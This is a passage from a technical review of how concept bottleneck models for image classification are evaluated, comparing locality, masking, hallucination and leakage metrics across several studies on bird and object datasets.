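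Even a model that reads concepts from local patches could do badly on this metric. The local CBM of Saralajew and colleagues scores a concept by its best match anywhere in the photograph, so pasting a white belly into the corner of a photograph of a dark-bellied bird could sharply raise the "white belly" score. The increase would count as a violation under locality leakage, even though the model had responded to a real white belly.

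### Comparing images with the same label

The second metric, locality intervention, avoids artificial images by comparing real ones:

$$h_{\mathrm{int}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \max_{\substack{x'\in X\\ y_c(x')=y_c(x)}}\ \big|g_c(x')-g_c(x)\big|$$

Here X is the dataset and $y_c$ is the concept label. The formula requires only that the two images have the same label for the concept. It doesn't hold the local region fixed, although Raman and colleagues describe this as changing the features outside that region. This makes little difference on the synthetic shapes, because the squares look much alike, but the bellies in two photographs of white-bellied birds can differ in size, lighting and angle.

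The metric can therefore be wrong in both directions. A model that looks only at the belly might predict 0.95 for a sunlit belly and 0.60 for a shaded one, a difference of 0.35. Another model might recognise species from their heads and predict 0.99 for every white-bellied species, a difference of zero, without ever using the belly.

Raman and colleagues used the metric to study how varied the training data need to be. They trained models on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset, and the metric fell as they included more combinations. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on eight shapes and 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes from which they took ten kinds of object as concepts.

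This agrees with the evidence that fixed combinations of labels lead models to use the wrong features. But removing combinations also removes their training images, so a model trained on fewer combinations has less data. CUB with class-level labels has at most 200 combinations, one per species, so using a quarter of them would mean training on about 50 species. The higher values might reflect poor predictions for unfamiliar birds, regardless of which regions the model used.

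### Masking the right part and another part

The third metric comes in two versions. Let $M(x,c)$ be the image with the local region of concept c replaced by a constant colour, and let $S_c$ be the set of concepts whose local regions don't overlap with that of c. Relevant masking is

$$h_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\big|g_c(M(x,c))-g_c(x)\big|$$

and irrelevant masking is

$$h_{\mathrm{irr}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{c'\in S_c}\big|g_c(M(x,c'))-g_c(x)\big|$$

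A model that respects locality should have a high relevant value and an irrelevant value near zero. On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out the pixels around the part's annotated point, up to a distance of 30% of the image width, except those closer to another part. On COCO, they blacked out the object's bounding box.

Besides the seven-layer CBM, they tested the Label-free CBM and two models that represent each concept with more than one number. A concept embedding model (CEM) uses a vector for each concept, and ProbCBM uses a normal distribution over vectors to express uncertainty.

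| Images | Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
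| COCO | CBM, seven layers | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, masking the part named in a concept changed the CBM's predictions by 0.113 on average, only slightly more than the 0.107 from masking an unrelated part. When Raman and colleagues compared individual parts, masking the belly changed predictions about the back by 0.10, about as much as it changed predictions about the belly. The difference was larger on COCO, where masking the relevant region had about one and a half times as much effect as masking an irrelevant one.

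Raman and colleagues also take the small relevant values as a bad sign, writing that predictors lose at most 15% of their accuracy when the concept is fully hidden. But the metric measures changes in predicted values, not accuracy, and it averages over absent concepts as well as present ones. If one concept in ten is present, a perfect predictor falls from 1 to 0 for that concept and stays at 0 for the other nine, so its relevant value is 0.10. On the shapes, where one of every two concepts is present, the same predictor would score 0.50, as the seven-layer CBM did. The value of 0.113 on CUB is therefore not suspiciously low. The evidence against the model is that the irrelevant mask had nearly the same effect.

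### Where the tests disagree

On the synthetic shapes, locality leakage and masking rank the seven-layer CBM, the CEM and the ProbCBM in almost opposite orders. The seven-layer CBM has the worst possible leakage but by far the best masking result. Hiding the shape a concept refers to changes its predictions almost ten times as much as hiding another shape. The CEM and ProbCBM have lower leakage, but hiding an unrelated shape changes their predictions nearly as much as hiding the relevant one.

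Leakage and masking can disagree because leakage depends on the most damaging change the search can find, while masking makes one fixed change that isn't chosen for its effect on the model. Leakage matters to someone who expects deliberate tampering. Masking is closer to the purpose of a heat map, which is to show where the evidence lies in an ordinary photograph.

Raman and colleagues recommend models such as CEMs and ProbCBMs where possible, because their richer concept representations should help them distinguish concepts. Their lower leakage supports this, but the masking results mostly don't. Raman and colleagues cite a larger gap between relevant and irrelevant masking for ProbCBM on COCO. The ratio is larger than the ordinary CBM's (3 to 1 against 1.5 to 1), but the difference is smaller (0.016 against 0.049). On CUB, ProbCBM's predictions barely change whichever part is masked.

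Very confident predictions could also produce such small changes. If a probability falls from 99.9% to 99%, it changes by only 0.009, although the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1. Comparing changes in the odds, or in the score before the model converts it to a probability, would show whether ProbCBM ignores the masked parts.

Measures of concept leakage can also miss this problem, because a concept's value can reveal nothing about other concepts and still change when someone alters pixels outside that concept's region. The oracle impurity score, which measures how much one concept's predictions reveal about other concepts, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for networks of every depth on the two-shape images, while locality leakage varied widely.

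### Predicting a concept without seeing it

Raman and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for non-local predictions. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and can use rules of the form "if concept i has value r, then concept c has value q". Their Theorem 6.1 considers s such rules. Each is correct in at least a share 1 − α of the images where it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of all images. The theorem states that a predictor using only the known concepts can reach an error of

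$$\epsilon\le\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

The predictor uses the first rule that applies and outputs "absent" if none does. With five rules, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 0.081. A model could then predict "white belly" correctly in about 92% of images without using the part of the image that shows the belly.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that the rules don't apply, as if the known concepts were independent. Suppose instead that the five known concepts always occur together, in half of the images. When they are present, 95% of the birds have white bellies, and when they are absent, 50% do. Every condition of the theorem holds, but in half of the images no rule applies. The best predictor based on these concepts has an error of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275, more than three times the bound. The theorem therefore needs an unstated independence assumption,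 which would exclude the correlated concepts it is meant to explain.

Even without the theorem, one strongly correlated concept can be enough to predict another. But it does not follow from either the theorem or the correlation that training will produce a predictor that ignores the named part.

### Blank patches and hidden parts

A black disc on a bird is unlike anything in the training photographs, so a prediction may change because the image is unfamiliar and not because evidence is missing. In the synthetic training images, every position holds a shape, so an empty position is also new to the model. This might explain why the CEM's and ProbCBM's predictions change when irrelevant shapes are masked. Masking irrelevant regions partly controls for the problem, because a general reaction to blank patches should appear whether the masked region is relevant or not. Raman and colleagues repeated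 the CUB test with patches in the average colour of the training images and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the patches being black.

The opposite problem is that the model may infer the hidden part from the rest of the bird. A birder who sees only a gull's head can say that its belly is white, but would still look at the belly if it were visible. Raman and colleagues enlarged a mask over the tail from 1% to 30% of the image width and found that even large masks had little effect on confident predictions of tail colour and shape. They suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from the chest, perhaps because some training photographs hide the tail.

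Training on class-level labels encourages this kind of inference. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. They reason that a model can do much better than 82% on class-level labels only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible. Such a model has learned to predict "white belly" even when a branch hides the belly, and a blank patch hides it in the same way. If the prediction doesn't change when the belly is masked, that is a failure of locality, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the belly when it is visible.

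Replacing a part instead of hiding it shows the model evidence that contradicts the rest of the bird. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) did this with 38,400 synthetic images of 33 CUB species, each image with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They used a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. This generator produced the jay alongside another bird with a yellow crown, and the two shared some of the noise in the early steps so that the jay acquired the crown. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

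An independently trained CBM with class-level labels had a concept accuracy of 96.7% on the CUB test photographs. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute 40.8% of the time and still predicted the old one 48.4% of the time. The version trained with instance-level labels predicted the old attribute less often (26.4%), as expected on the labels view, but it also detected the new one less often (32.8%).

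Every CBM that Bader and colleagues tested detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which they treat as chance. But 50% is an odd baseline for models that answer "absent" for most concepts, and comparing detection of the new attribute with detection of the old one is more informative. The CEM did best on this comparison, detecting the new attribute 45.7% of the time and the old one 12.8%. Yet Saralajew and colleagues report that a CEM's concept scores barely change when the supporting part is hidden. The two studies trained their own models, and the CEM in *SUB* was only 81.3% accurate on CUB concepts, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, they would fit a model that uses a part when it is visible and infers the concept without it when it is hidden.

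The benchmark has no unaltered version of each generated bird, so it can't show how much a prediction changed when only the crown was altered. Its images also come entirely from a generator, which may introduce other differences.

Other researchers hide the background instead of a part. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model, LD-CBM, was less sensitive to background masking than its competitors, based on one training run per model and dataset. Masking the background can reveal that a model recognises a gull by the sea behind it, but not that a model predicts belly colour from the head, because the head and belly both remain visible.

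*Certified, Not Explained* (2026) presents a medical CBM in which hidden regions provably have no effect. The model processes an image as a sequence of patches, and for a given mask, neither the concepts nor the diagnosis can depend on the patches it covers. This guarantee does not establish that the mask keeps the right patches. The masks ranked evidence no better than maps made after training, and they beat a simple preference for the centre of the image only when the crop no longer placed the nodule there.

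### Combining a map with a masking test

A map and a masking test can fail for different reasons, so comparing them is more useful than relying on either alone. The table is for cases where the researcher has also hidden an unrelated part of similar size and found little effect.

| | Hiding the named part changes the prediction | Hiding the named part changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Map peaks on the named part | The model probably uses the part, as the map indicates. | Other regions can replace the part, or the map misrepresents the model. |
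| Map peaks elsewhere | The model needs the part, but the map places the evidence somewhere else. | The model probably relies on another region, or can infer the part from it. |

The "forehead::gray" example belongs in the bottom-right cell. The natural next test for such cases is to hide the area under the map's peak. If the prediction still doesn't change, the model may have several sources of evidence, and the researcher would have to hide them together.

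A location score is most misleading in the bottom-left cell, because the model loses points for an error in the map. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found this pattern in DINO, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. Some of the concepts inside the network were active on patches away from the rabbit, fox or cat in a photograph, yet hiding the animal removed the concept. The network developed these concepts by itself, so they are not the named concepts of a CBM, but a concept in a transformer-based CBM could also be active away from the region it depends on.

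The locality-aware CBM of Jeon and colleagues is an example of the top-right cell. Its highlighted area usually contained the right part, but its concept scores kept most of their value without that part. Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain would not identify such a case, because each combines map quality and model behaviour in one number.

Raman and colleagues' results on CUB don't fit any of the four cells, because the unrelated mask had almost the same effect as the relevant one. A researcher therefore can't tell how much of the change comes from losing the named part and how much from damage to the picture. The average could also hide concepts that do depend on their own parts. Sorting each concept into one of the four cells, using the same model for both the maps and the masked predictions, would show how often a low location score means the model doesn't need the named part.

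## Whether the right location means the right concept

Suppose the map for "grey forehead" is faithful and peaks on the forehead, and hiding the forehead makes the prediction collapse. The model then depends on the right part of the bird, but it may not have detected that the part is grey.

### Concepts that share a region

"Grey forehead" and "white forehead" refer to the same patch of the bird, so the same map is correct for both. A predictor might learn to find foreheads but not to distinguish their colours, and so give both concepts a value of 0.8 whenever a forehead is visible. On five birds with grey foreheads and five with white ones, every map would peak on the forehead and the trustworthiness score would be 100%, but each concept prediction would be right for only five of the ten birds. The score doesn't reflect these errors because it doesn't use the predicted values and leaves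 out the photographs in which the false alarms occur. A masking test wouldn't expose them either, because hiding the forehead would lower both values.

Many concepts in CUB share a location. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, matched the 112 commonly used CUB concepts to 12 body parts. Six colours and two patterns share the head, 12 concepts share the wing and 14 share the tail. Altogether, 89 concepts share 12 locations. A model with 12 part detectors and no ability to recognise colour, pattern or shape could therefore get a perfect location score on all 89.

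Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a model's maps distinguish a white throat from a white belly, which have the same colour but are different parts. The opposite test would keep the part fixed and check whether birds with grey foreheads get higher "grey forehead" values than birds with white ones. This would require predicted values rather than maps. Huang and colleagues report that the full ProtoCBM scores 40.2 points higher on average than the vanilla CBM. However, one of its losses pulls the maps of all forehead concepts towards the same centre. This is reasonable for location, but it means the higher score is no evidence that the model distinguishes the colours.

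The other 23 concepts, which include overall size, body shape and primary colour, have no single matching part. A map for "small size" has no correct peak, because judging size requires the bird's whole outline and something to compare it with. Cropping each photograph to the bird, as Huang and colleagues did, removes most of the information about size, so a model would have to infer it from the bird's proportions or species. "Bill shorter than head" depends on two parts, but Aysel and colleagues match it only to the bill, so a predictor that ignored the length of the head could still pass.

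### The right part but another property

A model trained on class-level labels can recognise the species from the head and predict all the concepts that go with that species. The map then highlights the head, which is the wrong place for "white belly" but the right place for "grey forehead", even though the model predicts both concepts in the same way. The local CBM of Saralajew and colleagues relied on the head for most concepts, so some of its success in locating head concepts may have come from recognising the species.

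The predictor could also use a property that usually accompanies the named one. A "white forehead" predictor might respond to brightness, so that a grey forehead in strong sunlight counts as white. If such photographs are rare in the test set, the predictor will still have high accuracy and well-placed maps, and it will respond strongly to masking. A researcher would have to change the light and keep the plumage the same to find the error. Bader and colleagues ran a similar test with altered birds, such as the blue jay with a yellow crown, and CBMs often failed it.

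### Importance, presence and location

Aysel and colleagues measured three things separately for a PCBM with a ResNet-18 backbone and a species accuracy of 59.1%. Their importance metric compares a concept's weights for the 200 species with the annotators' values for those species:

$$\rho_j=\frac{\theta_j\cdot V_j}{\|\theta_j\|\,\|V_j\|}$$

Here $\theta_j$ contains the weights of concept j and $V_j$ the annotated values. The result lies between −1 and 1. "Grey forehead" scored 0.62 and "black eye" −0.63. When Aysel and colleagues replaced the weights with the model's average concept values, the scores changed to −0.20 for "grey forehead" and 0.82 for "black eye."

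These negative scores may not mean the model has a concept backwards. Adding the same constant to a concept's weights for all species changes the metric but not the predicted species. The version based on concept values has a similar problem. If a species with grey foreheads has an average value of −1 and a species without them has −3, the model ranks the two correctly, but the metric is −0.32. Subtracting the mean from both lists before comparing them would avoid this.

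The existence metric ranks concepts by their contribution to the predicted species (concept value times weight), then calculates the share of the top concepts that are in the image's labels. The top concept was present in 49.3% of all test photographs and 55.4% of the correctly classified ones. For the top five concepts, the share across all photographs was 41.2%.

In one photograph of an American redstart, which has a black throat, "white throat" ranked first and "black throat" fourth. A map that peaked on the throat would be in the right place for both concepts. Aysel and colleagues treat the white throat as an error, but the ranking doesn't prove that the model detected a white throat. A concept value of −2 multiplied by a weight of −0.5 gives a contribution of +1, so correctly detecting that the throat isn't white could also raise the species' score. The existence metric counts this use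 of an absent concept as a failure.

For the location metric, Aysel and colleagues weight the feature map by the concept's vector, then check whether the annotated point lies in the most strongly highlighted part of the image. With average pooling, the weighting divides the concept value among the cells in the same proportions as Grad-CAM does before it removes negative values.

| Share of the image highlighted | Top concept's point inside | Expected if the area were placed at random |
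|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 3/12 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 6/12 | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column is the share of the image highlighted. Always highlighting the centre would probably score higher than that share, so the maps are at best slightly better than guessing.

The formula for the location metric includes the top-ranked concepts whether or not the bird has them, so "white throat" on the redstart would count as a success if its map covered the throat. Without a joint count, a reader can't tell how often a concept was present and its map was in the right place. If the rates of 49.3% and 33.4% applied to the same cases, the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 33.4%.

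Aysel and colleagues describe their metrics as sanity checks, not as measures of how useful an explanation is. They also expect a traditional CBM with per-image labels to do better than PCBM, but they don't test one. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the vanilla CBM with class-level labels had a lower location score than PCBM on the same backbone, so per-image labels would have to reverse that order for the expectation to hold.

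### Concepts that are missing from the image

CBMs based on CLIP use its score for how well an image matches a concept's name. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether this score depends on the concept being visible. They chose a concept, a class that normally has it and another class that doesn't. For the first class, they separated images that show the concept from those that don't. They compared the groups on repeated random samples and measured how often the group without the concept had the higher average score.

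| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

Guessing would give a failure rate of 0.50. On CUB, the average score differed by only 0.03 depending on whether the part was visible, but fell by almost 3 when the class was changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination. They acknowledge that the images without the concept include more close-ups, which tend to raise the score, so framing may explain some of the failures.

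The maps didn't reveal this problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues made them by dividing the CLIP score into contributions from each image patch. On ImageNet, the maps for object parts classified 70.9% of pixels correctly and had a mean IoU of 46.2%. But the score separated images with the concept from images without it with an AUC of 0.495, slightly worse than guessing. A map can therefore overlap moderately well with a visible tail even when the score doesn't indicate whether a tail is visible.

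Their remedy, CHILI, gives more weight to the attention heads whose maps match the outlines of concepts in a set of annotated images. An attention head is a component of a transformer that combines information from different patches. The weight of head h in layer l is

$$w_{l,h}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{IoU}}\big]$$

where IoU measures the overlap and α controls how quickly the weight rises. CHILI multiplies each head's map by this weight, after filtering out isolated spikes, and adds up the results to get an "object" score.

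CHILI raised the AUC to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI. On CUB, it raised the AUC from 0.485 to 0.533, almost the same as a competing method's 0.532. CHILI doesn't remove evidence from outside the part, because each weight applies to the head's whole map. Kazmierczak and colleagues published the method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. The published abstract omits the preprint's claim that CHILI localizes a concept's pixels.

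Using the object score in a CBM lowered species accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 65.05% to 64.90%. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that signals from the object dominate the decision on this dataset. But the object score barely tracks whether a part is visible (AUC 0.533). It may instead have kept the species information in the original score.

### When another part gives the right answer

A predictor can also be right about a part without using it. If nearly all birds with white breasts also have white bellies, the predictor can accurately infer the belly's colour from the breast, though a location score counts this as a failure.

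Under the definition in Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, it need not be one. They study the projection π that turns the network's features f(x) into concept values, and call it faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on the images of the actual task:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(f(x)),c)\big]$$

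The definition doesn't mention regions, so a predictor that uses the breast is as faithful as one that uses the belly if their errors are equally low. This kind of faithfulness is different from map faithfulness.

There is a reasonable case for this view. "White belly" is a statement about the bird, and its truth doesn't depend on how the model worked it out. If a branch hides the belly, inferring its colour from the breast is sensible. The CHILI test, however, counts a high score for a part that isn't visible as a hallucination. The disagreement is partly about what the label means. Class-level labels describe what a species normally has, while Kazmierczak and colleagues ask what the photograph shows.

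Aysel and colleagues argue the other side. They see little use in an explanation that a picture shows a cow because of its hooves when no hooves are visible, even though a model may correctly infer hooves from other features that hoofed animals often share. The explanation can also count the same evidence twice. If a model predicts both "white breast" and "white belly" from the breast, its label predictor adds the two together, and a user sees two reasons for the species instead of one. Predicting the belly from the breast is fine as long as the correlation holds, but the explanation should not present the belly as separate evidence.

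The prediction may also stop being accurate when the images change. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained concept projections in several ways and measured class accuracy with two classifiers, one that learned from the predicted concepts and one that applied the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes.

| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
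|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images that look different, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Images from the task, 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The projection in the second row had a concept accuracy of 0.98 on the kind of images it was trained on. The drop to 0.77 shows that concept accuracy on one set of images may not carry over to another. This drop is only indirect evidence about correlated bird parts, because the experiment changed how the images looked but not the relation between parts.

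The learned classifier reached at least 99% accuracy in every row, so class accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are right. On CUB and three other datasets, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that trained concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random projections. With enough random projections, a classifier can recover most of the original features without relying on what the concepts are supposed to mean.

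Average concept accuracy can mislead too. The Grounding DINO model predicted about 85% of the concepts correctly, but applying the correct rule to its predictions gave only 4% accuracy, barely above the 1 in 36 expected from guessing. The model had trouble recognising when concepts were present, so many of its correct predictions were probably "absent".

Schmalwasser and colleagues also derive when wrong labels do no harm. For projections of the usual linear kind, the error in a concept's label must be unrelated to every feature $f_j$:

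$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,f_j(x)\big]=0$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the label used in training and $c^*$ is the true one. If $c^*$ means "a white belly is visible", class-level labels violate this condition, because the errors occur only in white-bellied species and a model can identify those species from the features. Random flips don't quite satisfy it either, since they label present concepts as absent and absent ones as present. With 25% of the labels flipped, the best predictions move from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25. Both are still on the correct side of 0.5, which explains why accuracy remained high.

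They propose comparing label sources by the average correlation between the label errors and the features. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation of three sources, at 0.142, but its concepts gave the worst result with the correct rule. A low correlation is therefore not enough to show that the labels produce usable concepts.

### Extra information in a well-placed concept

An accurate concept value from the right region can still contain too much information. Suppose two species are equally common and half the birds of each have grey foreheads. A model gives these values for "grey forehead":

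| | Grey forehead | Other forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Species B | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, but the exact number also identifies the species. If the two species have slightly different feather textures on the forehead, the model can get all this information from the forehead. The location score would then be perfect, and hiding the forehead would change the prediction.

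Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, require a faithful CBM to detect its concepts accurately and to encode nothing beyond their intended meaning. They measure concept leakage about the label y as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true concept gives no information about the species, while the predicted value determines it completely, so the leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. A similar measure compares the mutual information between two predicted concepts with that between the corresponding true concepts.

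The difference can hide leakage when a prediction is poor. If a value loses some of the concept's own information about the species but gains the same amount from elsewhere, the difference is zero. A misplaced concept does not always leak. A predictor that used the belly but always matched the forehead labels with values of exactly 1 or 0 would add no information about the species.

Their model, f-CBM, uses both images and text. Its training penalises leakage, and its final layer replaces each single weight with a flexible curve, which makes it less necessary to encode extra information in the concept values. Moreau and colleagues compared it with three other CBMs on 15 of the CUB species. The results with the larger CLIP backbone were as follows.

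| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Concept error | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 72.3 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Label-free CBM | 76.7 | 1.528 | 0.086 | 0.026 |
| CT-CBM | 77.8 | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| f-CBM | 85.3 | 0.273 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

Moreau and colleagues write that f-CBM has by far the least leakage on every dataset and with both backbones. These figures contradict that, because the independent CBM leaks less on both measures and has a lower concept error. f-CBM's advantage here is its species accuracy. With the smaller backbone, f-CBM did leak the least, but only by 0.026 to 0.029 less than CT-CBM.

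The CUB experiment is also weak evidence about how the models use photographs. Moreau and colleagues generated the text for each bird from its listed attributes, so a model could learn from the description that the bird's forehead was grey. They took their target concept values from a version of CLIP trained further on CUB attributes, so the concept error measures agreement with another model. The CHILI results are a reason to be cautious about such values, although the extra training may have improved them.

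The strongest evidence for f-CBM comes from a test on news articles with pictures, in which Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their target values, one after another. f-CBM's accuracy kept improving while CT-CBM's fell, which suggests that CT-CBM had relied on extra information that the replacement removed. Like the leakage measures, this test doesn't need Grad-CAM maps.

Accurate concepts don't prevent leakage. In the experiment with synthetic shapes, the projection that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on task images made no concept errors, but the full model scored 0.56 on a leakage measure where zero means no leakage.

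### The evidence each claim needs

A location score can support only one of the claims in this table, and each claim can hold while another fails.

| Claim about "grey forehead" | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is accurate. | Labels for each photograph, with separate error rates for birds that have the concept and birds that don't | The model may infer the colour from another part. |
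| The evidence is well placed. | A map that is faithful for this kind of network, the forehead's annotated position, and the score expected from guessing | The model may find the forehead without distinguishing its colour. |
| The prediction depends on the region. | A larger change from hiding the forehead than from hiding an unrelated part of similar size | The model may use the forehead only to recognise the species. |
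| The prediction tracks the named property. | Images of the same bird in which only the forehead's colour changes, with the grey value falling and the new colour's value rising | The exact value may also contain information about the species. |
| The value contains no extra information. | Low leakage, and better species predictions after true values replace predicted ones | The prediction may still be inaccurate or come from another part. |
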